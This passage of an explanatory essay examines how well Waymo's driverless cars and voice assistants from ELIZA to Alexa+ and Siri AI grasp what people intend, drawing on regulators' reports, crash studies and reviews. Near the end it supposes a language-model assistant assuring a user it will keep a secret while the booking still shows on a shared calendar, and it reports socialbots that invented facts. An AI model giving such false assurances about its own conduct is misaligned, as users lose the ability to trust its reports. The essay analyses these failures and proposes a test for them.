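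The violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading children. It sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The car had good reason to ask, but the assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

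In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the repair was supposedly complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

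The repair may have reduced incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while the period since then covers most of a school year. If incidents were spread evenly over that period, most could have come after the repair even if the weekly rate had dropped by well over half. The number of incidents also depends on how many cars were on the road. However, a complete repair should have left very few incidents unless there was another cause, such as remote staff giving wrong answers.

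Judging how serious the problem is would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. The 12 citations fell within seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles, but most of those miles were nowhere near a school bus. Twelve failures would be a rate of 1.2% if the cars met 1,000 stopped buses in that time, and 0.012% if they met 100,000. Waymo could presumably count these meetings from its records, but it has not published a figure.

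State directors of school transport have estimated, by extrapolating from one-day counts by bus drivers, that American motorists illegally pass stopped school buses about 40 million times in a school year. Without knowing how many stopped buses those motorists met, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars do better or worse. Still, a count of illegal passes by Waymo's cars is enough to refute a claim that they always stop, and parents might reasonably expect a machine to follow such a simple rule better than people do.

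### Construction zones

Waymo's trouble on freeways (American motorways) began when its cars drove into roadworks. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in April 2026 and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane. Waymo attributed this to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It took the cars off freeways, updated the software of 3,871 vehicles and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

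In November, three more Waymo cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling the driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers in these zones (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 17 November). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere.

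These seem to be mainly failures of perception and priority. People do use some understanding of others when they see a row of cones, since they know that a crew put the cones there to keep cars out, even where a gap is wide enough to drive through. But a rule against driving between cones would keep a self-driving car out just as well.

The state's order also cites a car that appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. A driver could physically pass on the side the officer has just left. Like the hand signals, the manoeuvre works because drivers realise what the officer is trying to do.

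The seven cars in May ran the same software and met the same kind of closure, so their failures should be counted as one mistake repeated seven times. If seven human drivers had gone through the cones on the same day, that would suggest a problem with the cones. Because the cars share software, a fault affects the whole fleet at once, but one good repair can also fix every car.

### Far fewer crashes than human drivers

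Waymo's cars have a very good crash record despite these incidents. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes that caused | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
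| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag to inflate in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The pedestrian figure is the most relevant to the woman at the kerb. If Waymo's cars crashed as often as human drivers, they would have been in about 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian, but they were in seven. For cyclists the figures were 65 and nine. The software may miss why people are standing at the roadside, but the cars hit far fewer of them than human drivers would.

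Waymo took data on its own crashes from the reports it must file under federal rules, and data on human crashes from police records. It included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and adjusted each city's rate to reflect the districts where its cars drive most. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo also raised the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that increase, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

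A company's study of its own safety deserves some suspicion, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result by another method. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarises the work of Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger. They read companies' descriptions of their crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The difference ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

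The institute had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and Waymo's results don't show how often those companies' cars crash.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than cars driven by people, and ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often. The advantage may be smaller for crashes from behind because other drivers find Waymo's cars a little hard to predict, for example when they hesitate at odd moments, or just because a car has less control over what happens behind it.

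The record shows that a car can lack full social understanding and still drive much more safely than people do. Human drivers understand pedestrians well but still hit them because they drive tired, drunk, too fast or while looking at a phone. A machine that watches in every direction and slows down when it is unsure can avoid most of those crashes with only a rough idea of what anyone is thinking. A low crash rate is therefore poor evidence that a car understands people.

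Crash statistics often leave out the consequences of self-driving cars misunderstanding people, such as a blocked ambulance, a family jumping back onto the pavement, or a car passing a school bus when no child is in the way. Both comparisons also exclude freeways, where California found an imminent hazard.

Lists of incidents are a poor way to judge self-driving cars. At the time of the council's meeting, Austin's public database held 248 reports about them, including collisions, near misses, stalled cars and failures to follow police directions, going back to 2023. The city doesn't verify the reports, and the number of self-driving cars on its streets has grown enormously since then. The total can't show whether the cars are getting better at following directions. It also can't show how they compare with human drivers, because nobody enters it in a database when a human driver blocks a junction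 or ignores a gesture. To find out, the city would have to record how often officers directed self-driving cars and how often the cars complied.

Some dangers come from people the car can't yet see. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA, which opened an investigation, said the child ran out from behind a double-parked car during the morning drop-off. The Waymo could not have predicted the child's path until the child appeared. A careful driver would slow down anyway, knowing that children who are late for school may run into the road. A self-driving car can be given a rule to do the same, and the investigators will have to decide whether this one was cautious enough.

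### Remote assistance

When a driverless car can't resolve a situation, it can contact human staff for remote assistance. Waymo's staff typically answer a question or suggest a route, and the car does the driving. Because the system includes these people, its success on a confusing street isn't purely evidence about the software.

Remote staff probably contribute little to the low crash rate, because a crash usually develops in a second or two, too quickly for a car to send a question and get an answer. Remote staff matter in the slower situations where the cars' social understanding is weakest, such as a junction full of police. Nobody can tell from public figures how often the cars would get stuck without their help.

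The Austin cases show that remote help can be late or wrong. In March it came only after emergency workers had waved at the cars for several minutes and then contacted the company. A council member called this a poor use of the workers' time. In January the remote assistant answered promptly but incorrectly. A driver on the spot would have seen the whole street, and possibly the children, while the assistant had to answer a narrow question about one vehicle.

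Standards for remote staff are also uneven. In a March 2026 letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Senator Edward Markey said that companies' policies and qualifications for these workers vary widely (Markey, 2026). California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* introduces standards for remote staff in that state.

The same rules let officials close an area to self-driving vehicles during an emergency. Any car already inside must leave, and no others may enter. An electronic boundary removes the risk that a car will misread a gesture, provided that someone draws the boundary in time and makes it large enough. Austin already expected companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from major emergencies. On the night of the shooting, the closed area was much smaller and wasn't in place quickly.

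## What scripted assistants could and could not do

Voice assistants deal with people almost entirely through conversation. Siri and Alexa were many people's first experience of talking to a machine, and in 2019 Landgrebe and Smith cited them as evidence that no program came close to human dialogue. But the designers of Siri and Alexa had mostly been trying to build something much simpler than that.

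### From speech to a scripted reply

Suppose somebody tells a scripted assistant to "book a table for two at seven". A typical program handles the request like this:

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
2. A classifier compares the text with a fixed list of intents, such as setting a timer, sending a message or booking a table. It picks the intent i with the highest probability P(i | text), or apologises if none is probable enough.
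3. Another component looks for the details that the chosen intent needs, called slots.
4. The program updates a state record, which lists the filled slots, the empty ones and the last question it asked.
5. A rule written by the designers uses the record to choose the next step, such as asking for a missing detail or making the booking.
6. The program puts the details into a prewritten sentence, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

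After the first sentence, the state record might look like this:

| Slot | Value | What the program does next |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2 | Nothing |
| Time | 7 pm | Nothing, since the rules assume that seven means the evening |
| Day | Empty | Assumes today, or asks |
| Restaurant | Empty | Asks which restaurant |

If the user then says only "Luigi's", the program can identify this as a restaurant's name because it has a record of its last question. It can complete the booking without representing why these two people are having dinner or whether either of them is looking forward to it.

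A mistake at one step carries over to the next. If the first three steps are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, about 86% of requests get through all three correctly. Some real components were less accurate than 95%. *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's account of a competition to build more talkative programs for Alexa, describes a classifier that picked the right topic out of 26 in 82.4% of cases.

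### "Don't tell Sam"

The user now adds, "Don't tell Sam, he thinks we're staying in." No intent on the list fits this, so the program will probably reply with an apology. A badly designed one might match "tell Sam" to the intent for sending messages and offer to send Sam the words "he thinks we're staying in".

Suppose a user asks a scripted assistant to book a restaurant and keep it secret from Sam. The assistant's state record has a slot for the restaurant but none for what Sam believes, and better speech recognition wouldn't change that. To keep the secret, the assistant would have to leave the booking off any calendar Sam can see and avoid reading out reminders when he could hear them. If Sam asked what was happening tonight, it would need an answer that didn't reveal the plan. It would also need to know when it no longer had to keep the secret.

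The designers could add an intent for hiding an event from someone, with slots for the event and the person. That would cover this request, but not "Sam knows about the dinner, but he thinks it's just the two of us." The designers would need to add a new feature for each kind of belief people might mention.

### Why people thought ELIZA understood them

People can feel understood by a program much simpler than these assistants. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, looked for keywords in what a user typed and applied rules to turn the user's own words into a reply. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about their family.

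Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in his program ELIZA. He wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

Joseph Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can say very little without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says, "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users likewise assumed that it had reasons for what it said, so they supplied the theory of mind in these conversations. This is a good reason not to take a user's sense of being understood as evidence that a program understands.

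### What people asked Siri and Alexa to do

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon released Alexa with the Echo speaker in 2014. At a launch event covered in *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), Amazon said customers in Japan had had nearly 30 billion exchanges with Alexa in three years. In the past year they had used it to control lights, air conditioners and other devices 2.6 billion times, and had played over 520 million hours of music on Echo devices. Amazon also mentioned alarms, weather forecasts and calls to grandparents as uses.

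If each device command was one exchange, these commands made up about a quarter of the total. Almost none of the listed uses require the program to consider what anyone believes, and scripted assistants handled them well enough that people used the assistants every day. The figures can't show what people would have liked to ask. A user whose first few complicated requests fail will soon stop making them, and the statistics will then include only that user's simple requests, such as playing music.

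### Facebook's M and Google Duplex

Facebook tried to remove the fixed list of requests by employing people. In 2015 it opened an assistant called M to a small group of Messenger users. M accepted almost any typed request, and human staff handled whatever the software couldn't. Facebook hoped the software would learn from them and gradually take over, but it closed M in January 2018. Wired reported that a source familiar with the project estimated automation had never exceeded 30%. Because staff handled the rest, M could be very helpful without showing much about what machines could do.

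Google took the opposite approach with Duplex, a program that phoned businesses on a user's behalf but couldn't hold a general conversation. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) explains that Google limited the program to a few tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or a haircut, that were narrow enough to study thoroughly.

Duplex was more flexible than the typical scripted assistant because it used a neural network trained on phone calls. The network also used the earlier conversation to help interpret ambiguous phrases such as "OK for 4", which could refer to a time or a party size. It could start again after an interruption or explain which Friday it meant. Duplex added an "um" where a person might hesitate, and could answer a simple "hello?" in under a tenth of a second.

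When Duplex detected that it couldn't finish a task, it passed the call to a human operator. Google said in 2018 that this happened in a minority of cases. A year later it gave more detail to the newspaper behind The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). A person made about 25% of the calls from the start, and a person stepped into about 15% of the others. So people took part in about 36% of calls:

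25% + (15% × 75%) ≈ 36%

People in a call centre made three of the newspaper's own four successful bookings. Google said it sometimes used a person because it wasn't sure whether a restaurant took reservations, or because the user might be a spammer. Some of the 36% were therefore precautions, and the software might have handled those calls.

During the one booking Duplex made by itself, the restaurant's manager unexpectedly asked whether there would be any children. Duplex said it was booking for a client and wasn't too sure. The answer was sensible and impressed the manager, but it would have worked just as well for a question about allergies or parking, so it doesn't show that Duplex could tell why a restaurant might want to know about children. A human assistant would probably have offered to find out.

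### The Alexa Prize

Amazon launched the Alexa Prize in 2016 for university teams building a "socialbot", a program able to chat with Alexa users about popular topics. According to Amazon's *Five Alexa Prize finalists announced* (2020), to win the $1 million research grant, a socialbot had to earn a rating of at least 4.0 out of 5 from the judges, and at least two-thirds of its conversations in the final had to stay coherent and engaging for 20 minutes.

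The early socialbots used many of the same parts as other scripted assistants. According to *Conversational AI*, teams built components to detect the user's intent and to pick out names and topics. Some teams represented the conversation as a graph, in which each reply led to another point, and most used templates for at least some replies. A program could also expand a short answer before deciding what to say. If it had asked about a singer and the user said "yes", for example, it could turn this into "Yes, I love Michael Jackson".

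| Contest | Winner's rating | Length of conversations in the final | Ordinary users before the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.17 | Winner averaged 10 min 22 s | Median length about 1 min 24 s |
| 2018 | 3.1 | Winner averaged 9 min 59 s | Average rating 3.19, median length 2 min 8 s |
| 2020 | 3.81 | Finalists averaged under 6½ min | Average rating 3.47 |
| 2021 | 3.28 | Winner averaged 14 min 14 s | Average rating 3.41, median length about 2 min |

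*Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) gives the results of the first two finals, and *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) gives the medians for those two years. *Further advances in open domain dialog systems in the third Alexa Prize* gives users' average ratings for 2018 and 2020. VentureBeat's *Amazon taps its SocialBot challenge to boost conversational AI* reports that all three finalists in 2021 managed a 20-minute conversation at least once, which had happened only once in the earlier contests. But Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize* confirmed that no team had met the full conditions by then.

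Ordinary users left much sooner than the judges. The 793,000 conversations in the 2020 semi-finals lasted 19,000 hours, or about 86 seconds each. *Athena 2.0* (2021), which also gives the users' figures for 2021, reports that many people opened the feature by accident and left after a turn or two, which partly explains the short average. Users may also have been busy with something else, whereas the judges had agreed to talk. A human stranger speaking through an Echo might not have kept people for 20 minutes either, so the 20-minute target is hard to interpret without a human comparison.

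*Emory team makes finals in Amazon's Alexa Prize for artificial intelligence* (Clark, 2021) compares the design of Emora, which won the prize in 2020, to a flowchart. At each point, the program chose a path based on what the person had said. The longer the conversation went on, the more likely it was to miss a nuance and go off course. Jinho Choi, the team's adviser, pointed out that someone who has just bought a carton of milk needs a very different reply from someone who has just bought a house. A template for "I bought a" followed by a noun would give both the same reply.

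By the 2023 contest, teams could build their socialbots around language models. *Advancing Open Domain Dialog* (Johnston, Flagg and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for the first time, some were competitive without any handwritten conversations. Yet users gave lower ratings than in 2021. At the start of the final, the best weekly average was 3.50, and only a tenth of conversations lasted longer than 9 minutes 8 seconds. Johnston and colleagues think text chatbots had raised people's expectations. Users also disliked waiting for a reply, and the larger models were slower. The lower ratings therefore don't show that language models were worse at conversation than flowcharts.

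### Three causes of failure

Scripted assistants failed at the request about Sam for three separate reasons, and solving one would not have solved the others.

Because the list of intents was closed, the program couldn't handle a request its designers hadn't expected. Adding intents helps, but people's requests are too varied for a list to cover them all, which is why M needed so many staff. The closed list also had an advantage, since nobody could get a program that only set timers and played music to email a stranger.

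Even a program that could interpret any sentence would fail if it had nowhere to store what it learned about each person. The state record described a task, and programs often discarded it when the task ended. Some socialbots did better, such as Alquist, the 2021 winner, which remembered essential information about the user and used it later in the conversation. But recording that the user likes hiking is much simpler than recording that Sam thinks they are staying in, because the program has to keep Sam's belief separate from the fact that they are going out.

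The remaining problem was repairing misunderstandings. People usually correct one by referring to the part that went wrong, as in "no, seven people, not seven o'clock". A scripted assistant could handle such a correction only if its designers had planned for it. Otherwise it treated the words as a new request, and the user had to start again. Designers could build in some ways to repair a conversation when the task was narrow enough, as they did with Duplex.

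Much of the need for repair came from faulty speech recognition rather than poor social understanding. *Conversational AI* cites research that found recognition errors were one of the main reasons users of voice assistants rephrased their requests. For example, an assistant that mistakes "seven" for "eleven" will get a restaurant booking wrong even if its social understanding is good.

### Alexa+ and the new Siri

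Amazon and Apple have now rebuilt their assistants around language models. Amazon's version, Alexa+, became available to everyone in Canada in June 2026 (Quintet, 2026, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians. Here’s What’s Changed*). By October it was free for Amazon Prime members (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Early access in Japan began on 29 October (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*).

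Apple promised a much smarter Siri in 2024 (Wirth, 2026, *We Tried The New Siri Beta*). It presented the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026 and scheduled it for iOS 27, the iPhone software due that autumn. Siri AI runs on five models built from Google's Gemini and isn't available in the European Union, according to Pritchard (2026) in *Gemini-Powered Siri*.

Early reviews of Siri AI were mostly favourable:

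- Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, found it imperfect but "off to a solid start".
- Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, called it practical but plain.
- Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was satisfied after a month.
- Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, also used it for a month and considered it a much better Siri.

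These reviewers used test versions for two days to a month. Their agreement is good evidence that Siri has become more useful, but a reviewer's general impression can't show how often an assistant misjudges what someone knows.

### Which limits went and which remain

Users no longer have to phrase requests the way the designers expected. At the Japanese launch of Alexa+, a presenter asked it about free weekends in July, then equipment for a mountain walk, then recommended rainwear. When she told it to put the second one in her shopping cart, it did. She also asked for a table for four at her favourite restaurant at 7 pm on 20 November. This was the company's own demonstration, so it probably shows Alexa+ at its best, but language models routinely follow such changes of subject in typed conversation.

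The assistant is still limited to a list of actions, though, because it can do only what its connected services allow. To make a booking, the language model has to send a booking service the date, time and number of people, the same kind of details the old slots required. The assistant may interpret "don't tell Sam" correctly and still have no means of hiding one entry in a shared calendar.

The new assistants also store more information. Alexa+ can save a user's preferences. In October, Amazon (2026) announced new devices from Bee, whose AI turns the owner's conversations into summaries and to-do lists and can pass them to Alexa+. This comes closer to the lasting record that scripted assistants lacked. But a record of what people said doesn't show who was meant to hear it, so the assistant still has to infer that.

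More memory could even make secrets harder to keep. The old Alexa was fairly unlikely to reveal a secret because it stored little beyond things like reminders and calendar entries. Amazon promotes Alexa+ as an assistant for the whole household that can help children with homework and remind older people to take their medicine. If Sam lives in the house, he talks to the same speaker. Tests of language models with long memories have found that leaks accumulate over many tasks even when the rate per task is low.

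Misunderstandings have become easier to repair because users can now correct the assistant in ordinary words. Corrections may still fail, since models have often stuck to a wrong assumption they made early in a conversation. In speech, delays can also cause the user and the assistant to interrupt each other. A user who hears nothing for two seconds may start to repeat the request just as the assistant begins to answer.

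Johnston and colleagues found that the socialbots of 2023 also invented facts, contradicted themselves, and tried to change the subject before the user was ready. The bots were still poor at adapting to the same user from one session to the next. Newer models have probably reduced these problems, but independent tests that count such errors in Alexa+ or Siri AI are hard to find, so it is unclear how much home assistants have improved.

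A newer assistant may fail without the user noticing. When the old Alexa couldn't handle a request, it usually said so. A language model asked not to tell Sam about a booking might well reply, "Of course, I won't say a word," but the booking could still appear on the kitchen calendar. A human friend might forget about the calendar too, but would at least have meant the promise as a reason to be careful. The assistant's promise affects what it does later only if the system stores the secret and checks it before each reminder or reply.

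It would be easy to test whether an assistant keeps track of who knows a secret. One member of a household could tell it a secret, and another could later ask it about the evening's plans, the calendar and recent reminders. Researchers would need to try many kinds of secret and include cases where the second person already knows, so that an assistant couldn't pass by refusing to tell anybody anything.
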